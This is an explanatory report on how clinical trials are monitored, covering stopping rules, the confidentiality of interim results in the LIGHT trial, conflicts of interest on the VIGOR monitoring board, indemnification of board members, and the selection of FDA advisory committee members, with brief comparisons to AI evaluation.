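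For an individual woman, the added risk was small, about 8 extra breast cancers and 7 extra coronary events per 10,000 women per year. The case for stopping also depended on a test the designers had chosen years earlier, which gave more weight to later cancers because they expected hormones to take time to cause them. Without the weighting, the difference in breast cancer was borderline significant.

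### Torcetrapib, 2006

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and hoped it would prevent heart attacks. Its ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took the statin atorvastatin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, among those taking torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72 percent and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25 percent.

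On 2 December 2006 the monitoring board told Pfizer that 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, against 51 on atorvastatin alone. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug, on which it had reportedly spent about $800 million. By the approximation above, 82 against 51 gives a z-score of 2.69. A benefit with that z-score would not have crossed the Haybittle–Peto boundary at any interim look. In the final report (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2007), there were 93 and 59 deaths.

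### The cost of stopping early for benefit

Early stopping tends to exaggerate how well a drug works. In the five-look example, a trial can cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at the second look only if the drug group has at least 46 fewer deaths than the control group, out of 188 in total (71 against 117). Any trial that stops there will report at least 39 percent fewer deaths on the drug. At the final look, the same 46-death difference is a reduction of only 18 percent. If a trial of a moderately good drug stops early, chance has therefore almost certainly helped the result. A strict boundary makes early stops rarer but the exaggeration larger when they happen.

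Dirk Bassler, Matthias Briel and colleagues tried to measure the effect in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (*JAMA*, 2010). They matched 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, covering 63 medical questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials found a 20 percent cut in risk, the stopped ones would typically find a 43 percent cut. The gap was widest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 events, and having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

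Several statisticians, including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes, objected in letters to *JAMA*, mainly because comparing stopped trials with completed ones creates part of the difference it measures. Trials with lucky early results stop, so the trials that run to completion are disproportionately the unlucky ones, and their results are too low. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, simulates trials with a true effect of 0.35. Those that found a significant benefit at any of ten looks averaged 0.53, and the rest averaged 0.23. Treating the second average as the true effect would greatly overstate the exaggeration in the first.

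Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn calculated in 2009 that stopping a trial early introduces little bias if the trial has collected at least half of its planned information. In 2013, Manjula Schou and Ian Marschner showed that leaving trials that stopped early out of a combined analysis makes treatments look worse than they are.

The objections about the size of the effect are convincing, and 0.71 probably overstates the bias. But they do not resolve the concern about trials that stop very early, after few events. A Brazilian trial of clot removal after stroke stopped when 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up. Ciolino and colleagues note that its estimate barely changed when the investigators added the other 47 patients already enrolled, but 47 patients are too few to reveal much exaggeration.

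### What a stopping rule requires

A stopping rule for a drug or an AI model needs an outcome that people care about and can count. In drug trials, irregular heartbeats and cholesterol were easy to measure, and both improved while patients died. The outcome must also be common enough. A trial of blood thinners for COVID-19 patients at home ended after only 3 of 558 participants had a clot, because it could not realistically have enrolled enough patients to show a benefit.

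It also needs a comparison group. Heart attack survivors often die suddenly anyway, so doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide before CAST did not notice that the drugs were killing patients.

Someone must set the threshold for stopping a trial before seeing the results. Otherwise, people who believe in the treatment can always find a reason to wait for more data, and people who doubt it can stop the trial after one bad month.

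Finally, the harm has to appear while there is still time to act. Torcetrapib's harm appeared within two years. In the Women's Health Initiative, breast cancer rates in the two groups were similar for about the first four years, so a three-year trial would have missed the later increase.

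## How a monitoring board sees confidential trial data

A board can compare 90 deaths with 120 only if someone has sorted the deaths by treatment, but almost nobody else in the trial should be able to make that comparison. Trials therefore keep two separate records, one of what happened to each patient and one of which pill each patient received. Only a statistician who reports to the board combines them.

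### From the hospital to the closed session

Suppose a patient in the heart failure trial dies of a stroke. The hospital's research staff record the death on a case report form under the patient's number, without knowing which pill the patient was taking. Site monitors, who usually work for the sponsor or a contractor and don't know the treatment either, check the form for errors. A committee of specialists then decides whether the death meets the trial's definition of the outcome. The FDA expects this committee to work blinded even in trials where the patients and doctors know the treatment.

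The computer system that assigned the treatments holds the list linking patient numbers to pills. Before each board meeting, an independent statistician or statistical group combines the list with the outcomes and compares the two treatment groups. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance recommends that this statistician come from outside the sponsor and take no part in discussions about changing the trial. The sponsor's own statisticians take part in those discussions, without access to the list. In AI, by contrast, the developer usually sees test results before any outside assessor does.

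The independent statistician's report has two parts. The open part describes how the trial is running and combines data from both groups. It goes to the sponsor, which passes on anything useful to investigators and ethics boards. The closed part compares outcomes between the groups, and only the monitoring board receives it.

Even the total of 210 deaths can hint at how the treatments compare. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018), in *Data Monitoring Committees*, describe a cancer trial in which past experience suggests that 15 percent of the control group will survive two years. If the open report put survival at 25 percent across two equal groups, anyone could work out that about 35 percent of patients on the new drug were probably surviving. Some boards have presented pooled outcomes in open sessions, and the figures have reached investors. Fleming and colleagues would restrict them to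 the few people who need them, for example to check whether the trial is large enough.

A company's staff leave before the closed session, but government funders' staff have not always left. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, recounts that NHLBI staff saw the interim results of the Women's Health Initiative and took full part in the board's sessions. The institute refused to let the board discuss recommendations without them. NHLBI later began to allow private sessions, and NIAID excluded staff with any scientific involvement in a study from its interim monitoring. A public agency has no product to sell, but Fleming, DeMets and colleagues (2017), in *Data monitoring committees*, point out that staff who designed a trial and won its funding have an intellectual stake in the result.

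The minutes of the closed session record the comparisons the board discussed and its reasons for any recommendation. The board or the statistical group keeps these minutes while the trial runs, and the sponsor gets a written recommendation and a summary of the open session. The FDA may ask for the closed minutes after the trial. It also advises sponsors to archive the data set behind each interim analysis so that its reviewers can reconstruct what the board knew at the time. In its draft guidance, the FDA does not ask anyone to publish the minutes.

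### Why interim results stay secret

If word got out that 30 fewer patients had died on the tablet, some people would refuse to join a trial that gave them an even chance of placebo. Patients already enrolled might drop out if they suspected they were on placebo. Doctors' care and record-keeping might change too, as they can in a trial without blinding. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a guideline for reporting trials that change course according to interim results, warns that such shifts in behavior can make it impossible to combine data from before and after a leak.

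Letting the sponsor see interim results creates a different problem. Ellenberg imagines a trial of a drug meant to improve heart failure. Partway through, a similar drug turns out to prolong survival while doing little for heart failure itself, and the sponsor considers making survival the main outcome of its own trial. The change may be sensible, but if the sponsor has already seen its interim survival figures, nobody can tell whether it is reacting to the other drug's results or its own. Withholding those figures therefore also protects an honest sponsor, which can then change the trial without being suspected of picking the outcome that looked best.

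Interim trial results are kept secret for reasons unrelated to trade secrets. The secrecy applies even to the company sponsoring the trial, which usually owns the data, and it is no longer needed once the trial ends. A trade secret protects a company from its competitors, and the company can publish it whenever it likes. The confidential business information that the FDA withholds at public hearings may stay secret long after a trial ends.

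Nobody has measured how much damage leaks do in general. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* (Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and Thabane, 2017) reviewed 162 publications on whether boards should share interim results. Of these, 129 were based on their authors' views and only 6 on surveys. The case for secrecy depends mostly on reasoning like the above and on a few trials in which secrecy failed.

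### The LIGHT trial

Orexigen Therapeutics wanted to sell a weight-loss pill, Contrave, that combined the drugs naltrexone and bupropion. In earlier trials the combination had slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, so the FDA required a trial of its effects on the heart before approving the pill. That trial, called LIGHT, randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese people to Contrave or placebo and counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

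The FDA required Orexigen to rule out two hazard ratios, where the hazard ratio is the rate of these events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. To win approval, the company had to rule out a ratio of 2.0, a doubling of risk, after about a quarter of the planned 378 events. By the end of the trial, it had to rule out 1.4. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led LIGHT, and Thomas Fleming, the statistician who chaired its board, had originally proposed this kind of early approval, according to NEJM's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015).

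Early approval required an exception to the usual secrecy because someone at Orexigen had to send the first results to the FDA. Under a written data access plan, a small team would see the results, prepare the application and take no further part in the trial. The FDA also agreed to keep the results confidential.

In November 2013 the board released the first results to Orexigen. The results easily ruled out a doubling of risk, and the FDA approved Contrave in September 2014. By then the agency had learned that more than 100 people, including the company's board of directors, had seen the results. It decided that LIGHT could no longer be used to rule out a ratio of 1.4 and required a new trial, though it encouraged Orexigen to finish LIGHT. The agency also called the early data "far too unreliable" to support any further conclusion about the drug's cardiovascular safety, according to The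 Medicine Maker's *Premature Revelation*.

On 3 March 2015 the results became public through a patent and a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The patent claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk, based on the 41 percent reduction seen in the first quarter of the trial. BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015) reported that Orexigen's shares rose 32 percent. On the same day, the monitoring board reviewed results from the first half of the trial and saw that the apparent benefit had mostly disappeared.

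| Period | Events on Contrave | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 35 | 59 | 0.59 (95%: 0.39–0.90) |
| Second quarter alone | 55 | 43 | 1.29 |
| First half | 90 | 102 | 0.88 (99.7%: 0.57–1.34) |
| Whole trial, stopped at 64% of planned events | 119 | 124 | 0.95 (99.7%: 0.65–1.38) |

Most of these figures come from the final report, *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016). Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets calculated the ratio for the second quarter alone. The later intervals are wider partly because they allow for repeated looks at the data.

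There were good reasons to doubt the early benefit even without the later data. By the approximation in the previous section, 59 events against 35 gives a z-score of 2.48, well below the 4.3 or so that an O'Brien–Fleming boundary would require a quarter of the way through a trial. The most striking difference was in cardiovascular deaths, with 5 on Contrave and 19 on placebo. But among patients who had stopped taking their pills, there was 1 death in the Contrave group and 12 in the placebo group, and a drug is unlikely to protect people who no longer take it.

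The board recommended that the trial continue and that its results stay secret, so it could not correct the impression the patent had given. Nissen said publicly that the release was "strictly forbidden". John Jenkins, who directed the FDA's office of new drugs, said the company could face penalties, and its shares fell 11 percent in a day, according to BioCentury's *Orexigen falls following FDA comments* (2015).

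On 12 May LIGHT's steering committee recommended ending the trial. Orexigen agreed, as did Takeda, which had taken over as sponsor. After six weeks of negotiation failed to get the halfway results into the companies' announcement, the trial's leaders published them in their own press release, because they feared patients were taking Contrave in the mistaken belief that it protected the heart.

Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty argued in *JAMA* that LIGHT could have continued. In TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*, Nissen said the committee had not wanted to stop the trial but had no choice. Continuing would have yielded another 135 events, and the FDA had encouraged it even after the first breach. But the FDA had already ruled that the trial could not meet the agency's requirement, and only 27 percent of the Contrave group were still taking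 the drug after two years, so even a completed trial might have revealed little about long-term use.

According to the final report, Contrave's cardiovascular safety remained uncertain, and an answer would require a new trial and at least three or four more years. The drug stayed on sale in the meantime. In *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, Caffrey describes a warning in the *JAMA* editorial that another such episode could lead the FDA to demand full safety data before approving a drug.

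### Gaps in what reaches the board

The sponsor broke confidentiality in LIGHT, but a board can also be poorly informed when everyone follows the rules. It sees only the data the trial collects, and the sponsor largely decides what those will be when it plans the trial. LIGHT kept following patients after they stopped taking their pills and recorded 243 events. If follow-up had ended 30 days after patients stopped, it would have recorded 86. LIGHT also recorded deaths from other causes, which were not part of the main outcome. There were 39 on Contrave and 29 on placebo, and including them raises the hazard ratio from 0.95 to 1.02.

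Some sponsors collect the right data but write a charter that lets the board see only side effects. In a trial of a drug that prevents blood clots, such a board would learn how many patients had bled but not how many had avoided a heart attack, so it might recommend stopping a drug that was saving lives. In its draft guidance, the FDA tells sponsors to plan to give boards enough data to weigh benefits against risks.

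The data are also somewhat old by the time the board sees them. LIGHT's halfway analysis was ready on 3 March 2015, but it used a database that had closed on 3 February. Before a database closes, hospitals need time to report each event and specialists need time to judge it. A month's delay hardly matters for a cancer that takes years to develop. But moricizine killed patients within two weeks, so with the same delay, anyone who enrolled in the first half of that month would have been through the dangerous period before the board saw the data.

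Reports can also be wrong. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets mention two trials in which the treatment groups were swapped in the report to the board. In both, board members noticed that the pattern of side effects, benefits and patients giving up treatment did not fit the drug. If they had missed the error, they might have recommended stopping an effective treatment because it appeared harmful.

Board members depend heavily on the statistician who prepares their report, and when a company runs the trial, it normally pays for that work. Members can ask for more analyses, but they are unlikely to ask about a problem that the report gives them no reason to suspect. Separating the independent statistician from the trial team prevents knowledge of the results from influencing the trial's design, but it doesn't change who pays the statistician.

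Separation also has a drawback, because an outsider may know the trial less well and explain the results poorly. Ellenberg describes an alternative in which the trial's main statistician reports to the board, and a second statistician who has not seen the results takes over if the design needs to change. She thought in 2012 that opinion was moving toward full separation, and the FDA's draft favors it, but practice is more mixed. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 charters and found that seven gave the job of reporting to the board to an "independent" or "project" statistician, while one gave it to the trial's own lead investigators.

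### Treatment names or codes

Some sponsors and researchers want boards to see results for "group A" and "group B" without learning which group took the drug. They argue that this makes members more objective. A cardiologist who hopes the drug works might explain away a few extra deaths among patients taking it, but would have no reason to do so without knowing which group that was.

But boards have good reason to treat the groups differently, because stopping a trial for harm takes less evidence than stopping it for benefit. A board that doesn't know which group took the drug cannot tell which standard applies. Working with codes may partly explain why the CAST board waited seven months to stop the trial. Codes would also have made it harder to catch the two swapped reports.

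Side effects often reveal which group each code stands for. In LIGHT, 333 people on Contrave stopped taking it because of nausea, compared with 21 on placebo, and any physician on the board could have guessed which group was which. The FDA treats coded comparisons as unblinded data, so coding the comparisons does not allow a sponsor to show them to more people. The expert panel that Fleming and colleagues reported on in 2017 agreed that coding was counterproductive and could endanger patients. The arguments against codes are much stronger than the arguments for them, at least for a board watching for harm.

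Most of the charters that Eckstein and colleagues examined follow this advice. Ten gave the board unblinded data, and an eleventh expected members to look at it but let them choose not to. The charter for a company's breast cancer trial allowed the board only blinded data and didn't provide for it to ask for more. In a publicly funded European trial, the board started with blinded data and had to ask the trial's management committee to unblind it. Such a request would itself leak information, because the people running the trial would learn from it that the board had seen something unusual.

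These 13 charters may not be typical. Eckstein and colleagues requested the charters for 18 published COVID-19 trials and received four. Three of the five charters from company-sponsored trials became public only through lawsuits.

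## Independence, conflicts and legal protection of monitoring board members

In most company trials, the sponsor recruits the members of the monitoring board, signs contracts with them and pays them. Those members must be willing to tell the sponsor if its drug is killing people. Conflict-of-interest rules limit what else a member may receive from the company. The contract usually also settles who pays if a patient or an investor sues.

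### Four parts of independence

The FDA judges a board's independence by its members' relationships with the people who sponsor, organize, conduct and regulate the trial.

Financial independence means the outcome of the trial will not make a member noticeably richer or poorer. A cardiologist who owns shares in the company testing the heart failure tablet, or in the maker of a rival tablet, is not financially independent.

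Intellectual independence means that a member could accept either result of a trial. According to the FDA, people known for strong views on a treatment are usually unsuitable, even if no company has ever paid them. For example, a professor who has argued for 20 years that a class of drugs protects the heart may be slow to accept evidence that one drug in that class does not.

Professional independence concerns a member's career and colleagues. A member may hesitate to recommend stopping a trial if the sponsor funds the member's laboratory, or if a close collaborator is running the trial.

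The monitoring board as a whole is organizationally independent because its members do not work for the sponsor, have no other role in the trial, and can discuss the results without the sponsor in the room.

A board that met all four conditions perfectly might not know enough to do its job. The statistician David DeMets said in an NPR interview (*Q&A*, 2006) that people who understand a disease well enough to monitor a trial are probably doing research on it, and that some sponsor, perhaps a competitor, is probably paying for that research. He thought demanding absolute separation could leave boards with less expertise, which would also be bad for patients. The FDA similarly warns against defining independence too rigidly.

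### What the sponsor controls and what the rules say

Either the sponsor or the trial's steering committee appoints the board's members, and according to DeMets both have to agree on them, so a sponsor can turn down anyone it dislikes. The FDA also leaves it to sponsors to vet candidates for financial and intellectual conflicts, even though they would benefit from a friendly board. Sponsors have a reason to be strict, since the FDA may distrust a trial whose board looks compromised, but nothing stops them from choosing the most agreeable of the candidates who pass the vetting.

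The FDA's 2024 draft guidance says that members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for board service. That would rule out consulting for the company or giving paid talks about its products during the trial. The draft sets no dollar limit on shares, but it describes a financial interest as a potential conflict if the trial's outcome could substantially affect it. A few shares in a very large company might pass that test and still look like an ongoing financial relationship. Past consulting fees do not automatically disqualify anyone, although the draft warns against any tie that could appear to influence a member.

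A biostatistician might serve on the monitoring boards for trials of two competing heart failure drugs. If one drug is causing strokes, the biostatistician has information that matters to patients in the other trial but has promised to keep it confidential. The FDA asks that charters include a procedure for identifying and considering such concurrent service, but does not forbid it.

The draft also does not limit how often a company may appoint the same person. The agency wants boards to include people who have served before. On using a single board for all of a drug's trials, it cites the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership the FDA and Duke University founded to improve how trials are run. Members who follow a drug through several trials get to know its side effects. They also come to rely on the company for repeat work and may not want a reputation for being difficult.

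The draft includes neither a waiting period before a member may work for the sponsor after the trial nor a request that sponsors publish members' financial interests. By contrast, most of the FDA's outside advisers are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law.

### The VIGOR trial

In 1999 Merck was testing its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, against an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial, VIGOR, was meant to show that Vioxx caused fewer ulcers and stomach bleeds, and it did, but more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial confirmed the danger.

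In June 2006, public radio reporters revealed financial ties between Merck and members of VIGOR's monitoring board. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006), a blog post, quotes their findings. Merck had chosen Michael Weinblatt, a Boston rheumatologist, to chair the five-member board. At the time, Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock. Another member, David Bjorkman, first told the reporters that he had not advised or spoken for Merck while on the board, then found in his records that he had given talks for its speakers bureau in the summer of 1999. A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the closed sessions, and wrote the minutes.

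At its last meeting, in December 1999, the board decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial but asked Merck to analyze them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When Weinblatt insisted, the company proposed counting only the heart problems reported to it at least one month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed. Because of that cutoff, the article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. The journal's editors later objected that the trial had counted stomach problems for longer than heart attacks.

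Soon after agreeing to the cutoff, Weinblatt signed a contract to sit on a Merck advisory board for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. Some patients were still taking the trial drugs. A first check for $15,000 arrived a few weeks later. Weinblatt replied that the monitoring board had finished its work by the time he signed, that he had always used independent medical judgment, and that he believed he had followed the disclosure rules as best he could. The public learned of the shares and the contract more than five years after the trial's results appeared.

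The consulting contract, worth up to $60,000, was probably the larger conflict. Merck's share price fell by about 27 percent on the day the company withdrew Vioxx, and a fall of that size would have cost the Weinblatts about $20,000. But the contract came after the board had decided to let the trial continue, and the reporters did not show that Merck had promised it beforehand. Weinblatt had also pressed Merck for an analysis that the company wanted to postpone, which suggests that he was not simply trying to please it.

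Three outside experts, including Curt Furberg, thought in retrospect that the board should have stopped the trial early. Its members said they could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks, naproxen was preventing them, or both. Furberg answered that there was little evidence that naproxen protects the heart. By the end of the trial, there had been 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and 4 among those taking naproxen. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does, although with so few events chance could have widened the gap.

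The board's explanation also mattered less to the patients in the trial than to future ones, because volunteers on Vioxx were having more heart attacks than they would have had on naproxen, whichever drug was responsible. The board had to weigh that against fewer stomach bleeds, and a board without ties to Merck might have made the same choice. Nobody can now show whether the money affected the decision. The presence of a Merck employee in the board's private discussions makes it even harder for the members to show that it didn't, though Merck's lawyer said the employee had not stifled discussion.

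### Who pays if a member is sued

Suppose the heart failure results had been reversed, with 120 deaths on the tablet and 90 on placebo, and the board had let the trial continue. A man taking the tablet dies a month later, and his widow sues the members for negligence. She would have to show that a reasonably careful board would have recommended stopping and that her husband would then have lived. The members could answer that they had followed the charter and that only the sponsor could stop the trial. Even if they won, they might spend years on the case and a lot of money on legal fees.

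Investors and company employees might sue, as well as patients. Fleming and colleagues point out that investors and employees have money at stake in what a board recommends. A recommendation to stop a trial can wipe out much of a small company's value in a day.

Indemnification is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and any damages they have to pay. Drug companies often promise this to board members, but *Liability issues for data monitoring committee members* (DeMets, Fleming and colleagues, 2004) found that the contract language sometimes protected only the sponsor. In 2017 Fleming and colleagues were still seeing contracts that required members to indemnify the company. Under such a clause, a professor paid a modest fee to read reports twice a year could have to cover a drug company's costs in a lawsuit.

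Companies probably include these clauses because they reuse their standard contracts for consultants. A company may reasonably want compensation from a consultant who helps develop a product and whose bad work gets the company sued. But a board member's job is to protect patients, and that may mean giving advice that costs the company a lot of money. Fleming and colleagues therefore want contracts written specifically for board members.

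They also object to two other common terms. Some companies pay only if the member uses the company's lawyers. Ellenberg explains that those lawyers' first duty is to defend the company. If the company's best defense is that it relied on the board's advice, its lawyers can hardly do their best for both. Other contracts withdraw protection if a member was negligent, without specifying who decides. Most lawsuits against a member would allege negligence, so a company could use that exception to refuse to pay in the cases for which the member needs protection.

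Fleming and colleagues prefer a narrower exception, under which the sponsor pays unless a court finds gross negligence, willful misconduct or fraud. Ordinary negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, such as overlooking a worrying line in a long table of side effects, while gross negligence is an extreme failure, such as voting to continue the trial without opening the report. Because a court must make the finding, the sponsor cannot make that judgment itself about a member who has displeased it.

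Fleming and colleagues report that some experts on a panel feared full legal protection would encourage boards to take too many risks. Others replied that universities and companies routinely cover their employees, and that car insurance pays for accidents caused by negligence without making most people drive recklessly. Most of the panel favored strong protection, and they had the better argument. A member who fears being sued has a reason to recommend whatever is easiest to defend in court, which might mean stopping a useful trial because of a weak sign of harm.

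### Publicly funded trials

Members of boards for government trials may have less legal protection than members for company trials. In 2004, DeMets and colleagues found that members for government trials typically signed no agreement about the board's work. The NIH cannot just add an indemnity clause, because the federal Antideficiency Act prevents it from indemnifying people who are not government employees. The act generally forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not provided, and nobody can know in advance how much a lawsuit will cost.

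By 2012, several NIH institutes had worked around this by arranging coverage through their contractors, according to Ellenberg. A university may also cover board members who work for it, but outside members can be left without insurance, as *The child and adolescent psychiatry trials network (CAPTN)* describes. The network was based at Duke University, whose insurance generally covered board members who worked there but not independent contractors. Guidelines recommended that most of the board come from outside Duke, so the members who made the board independent had to find their own insurance. The network's organizers saw this as a barrier to recruiting qualified members.

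Ellenberg would prefer members to buy their own insurance and include the cost in their fees. But insurers need to know how often people sue board members and how much the cases cost, and very little of that information is public.

### Lawsuits against members

The organizers of the Duke network described lawsuits against board members as rare and knew of none that had succeeded. Some plaintiffs may still have received money, because Ellenberg had colleagues who had been consulted in such cases, all of which ended in confidential settlements. Fleming and colleagues wrote in 2017 that several members had been sued or required to give sworn pretrial testimony over the previous decade. They relied on personal communications and named no cases.

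The risk to any one member is therefore probably small, but outsiders cannot estimate it well. A deposition can burden even a member who is not being sued, because it takes time and may involve defending a decision made years earlier with much less information.

Members can also face legal trouble for publicly correcting a sponsor's misleading account of the results, because their confidentiality agreements usually last well after the trial ends. Fleming and colleagues say that such situations are rare but have led people to consider some form of mediation. A mediator would let members take a complaint to someone other than the company or the press.

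### Too few trained members

In an unpublished survey that Fleming and colleagues cite, only 8 percent of board members said they had received training for the job. Nearly all thought training would have been valuable before they first served. Few sponsors require it, though the FDA's 2024 draft guidance strongly encourages sponsors to consider what new members need to learn.

People can learn how a stopping boundary works from textbooks and short courses. It is harder to learn what to do when the results are worrying but have not crossed the boundary. Fleming and colleagues suggest apprenticeships, in which a board includes one newcomer who knows the disease and an experienced member to mentor them. Many of the experts they consulted liked the idea, but few boards had tried it. Fleming and colleagues would also like scientists from regulatory agencies to serve on boards when this does not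 conflict with their official work, which would add members who do not depend on drug companies for income.

In 2006 DeMets opposed requiring a board for every trial because there were too few experienced people to serve, and companies now cite the same shortage to argue for looser conflict rules. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports that the US drug industry's trade association asked the FDA for flexibility, including steps to reduce the effect of a conflict instead of excluding the member. The drug maker Samsung Bioepis argued that disclosure could sometimes be enough, especially for rare diseases with few experts. The companies are right that experts are scarce, but disclosing a conflict to the sponsor that appointed the member would not protect anyone.

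Hayes also reports that the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation complained to the FDA that the new draft guidance left out patient representatives, whom the 2006 guidance had included. A patient who badly wants a new drug may not be neutral about it, but can judge better than a cardiologist which side effects are worth tolerating. Patient members would also need training. *Survey shows DSMBs' structure, operations* reports that nearly 30 percent of 95 surveyed community members of ethics boards had never heard of a monitoring board.

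### Letting someone else appoint the board

Letting another body choose the members, pay them, or both would weaken the sponsor's influence. AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial offers a precedent, since the government convened its board and the board could complain to someone other than the company.

Having an outside body appoint the board would have solved only some of the problems in VIGOR. That body might have asked about the $73,000 in shares and picked another chair. But Merck could still have offered that chair a consulting contract a few months later, unless the rules also banned such work until some time after the trial. Outside appointment also would not have kept Merck's employee out of the closed sessions, though a rule about who could attend would have been enough to do so.

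A public body would have its own interests in a trial it had helped to design or fund. The Antideficiency Act would also be an obstacle if the body tried to indemnify members. Fleming and colleagues suggest a shared insurance pool for members. The same pool could cover their pay as well as their legal costs, with companies contributing a fixed amount for each trial. Companies would still bear the expense, but members would not have to negotiate with the company whose drug they were reviewing.

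The case for separating payment from the sponsor is good in principle, but it rests on reasoning and a few episodes rather than any comparison of how the two kinds of board perform. The outside body would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts, many of whom already work with drug companies. A ban on consulting for the sponsor during the trial and for a year or two afterwards would be cheaper to introduce and would have ruled out the most troubling payment in VIGOR.

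## How FDA advisory committee members are chosen and their conflicts managed

A drug company can reject candidates for a monitoring board but not for an FDA advisory committee. Most committee members become temporary federal employees, and it is a crime for them to advise on a matter that affects their own finances unless the agency permits it.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the functions it performs. The act does not define balance, which leaves the FDA a lot of freedom. The agency's own rules, in 21 C.F.R. Part 14, also require voting members to be experts in the committee's subject and to have varied training and experience.

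People can disagree about whether a committee is balanced. In July 2026 an FDA committee considered several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026) reported that the committee would include promoters of the products, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* reports that the committee then voted 8–6, with one abstention, to let pharmacies prepare two of the peptides, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. Critics can call such a panel stacked, while the agency can reply that a balanced committee should include some supporters.

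### Who sits on a committee

In early 2009 the FDA had 31 advisory committees, one of them divided into 18 panels. According to *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), a study the FDA commissioned, a committee at the time had about ten standing members, who served staggered four-year terms. They could serve up to eight years in any twelve, but not two terms in a row. Under Part 14, the commissioner can remove a member early for good cause, such as frequent absence or a bias that prevents objective advice.

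To fill a vacancy, the FDA publishes a notice asking for nominations. Staff read the candidates' résumés, collect letters of recommendation and check financial reports for recurring conflicts of interest. The law also requires the agency to ask medical societies, patient organizations, product developers and other groups for referrals at least every 180 days. A drug company can therefore suggest candidates but cannot block them.

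FDA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that word of mouth was their most effective way of recruiting advisory committee members. But it produced a limited number of candidates, and GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* concluded that wider outreach might have helped.

On 30 September 2026 the FDA announced a nationwide recruitment drive, with one notice seeking scientific experts for every committee with a current or expected vacancy and another seeking consumer representatives. Candidates apply through one online portal. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said the agency wanted people with "real-world experience, and fresh perspectives". Two weeks later, The Cancer Letter's *FDA seeks nominations for the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee* (2026) reported a further call for voting members, with a deadline of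 14 December. An open call can reach people current members would not think to recommend, but it is too early to know whom the agency will appoint.

The FDA can also add temporary members for a single meeting to make up a quorum or supply a missing specialty. For the heart failure tablet, it might add two heart failure specialists and a statistician to its heart and kidney committee. Temporary members made up 42 percent of the 1,218 participants at the 83 meetings that GAO reviewed from 2004 and 2006. Only some of them vote. The agency chooses them when it already knows which product is under review, so it has more influence over the outcome than the fixed terms of standing members suggest.

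Committees also include people who represent particular groups. The law requires a consumer representative on drug committees. Consumer representatives must be able to analyze scientific data, and they usually vote, except on device panels. Since 1991 the FDA has also appointed patient representatives, who have the disease in question or care for someone who does. An industry representative speaks for companies in general and does not vote on the product.

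Patient and consumer representatives seldom receive money from drug companies, but the groups they help run often do. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 drug committee meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that had taken drug company money that year. At 11 percent, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently. Earlier surveys cited in the paper found that at least two-thirds of patient groups take money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, so avoiding such ties altogether would be hard.

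### Screening members for a meeting

Apart from the industry representative, committee members who are not already federal staff serve as special government employees, temporary appointees expected to work no more than 130 days a year. They fall under 18 U.S.C. § 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law for federal employees. The FDA checks their finances before appointing them and again before each meeting, because the same shares may create a conflict at a meeting on heart failure but not at one on asthma.

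Once the FDA schedules a meeting on the heart failure tablet, it sends each member a memo naming the product and the companies the meeting could affect, including makers of rival drugs. Each member then fills out Form 3410, a confidential report of investments, jobs, grants, patents, consulting and paid talks. FDA staff look for any interest that the committee's advice could affect.

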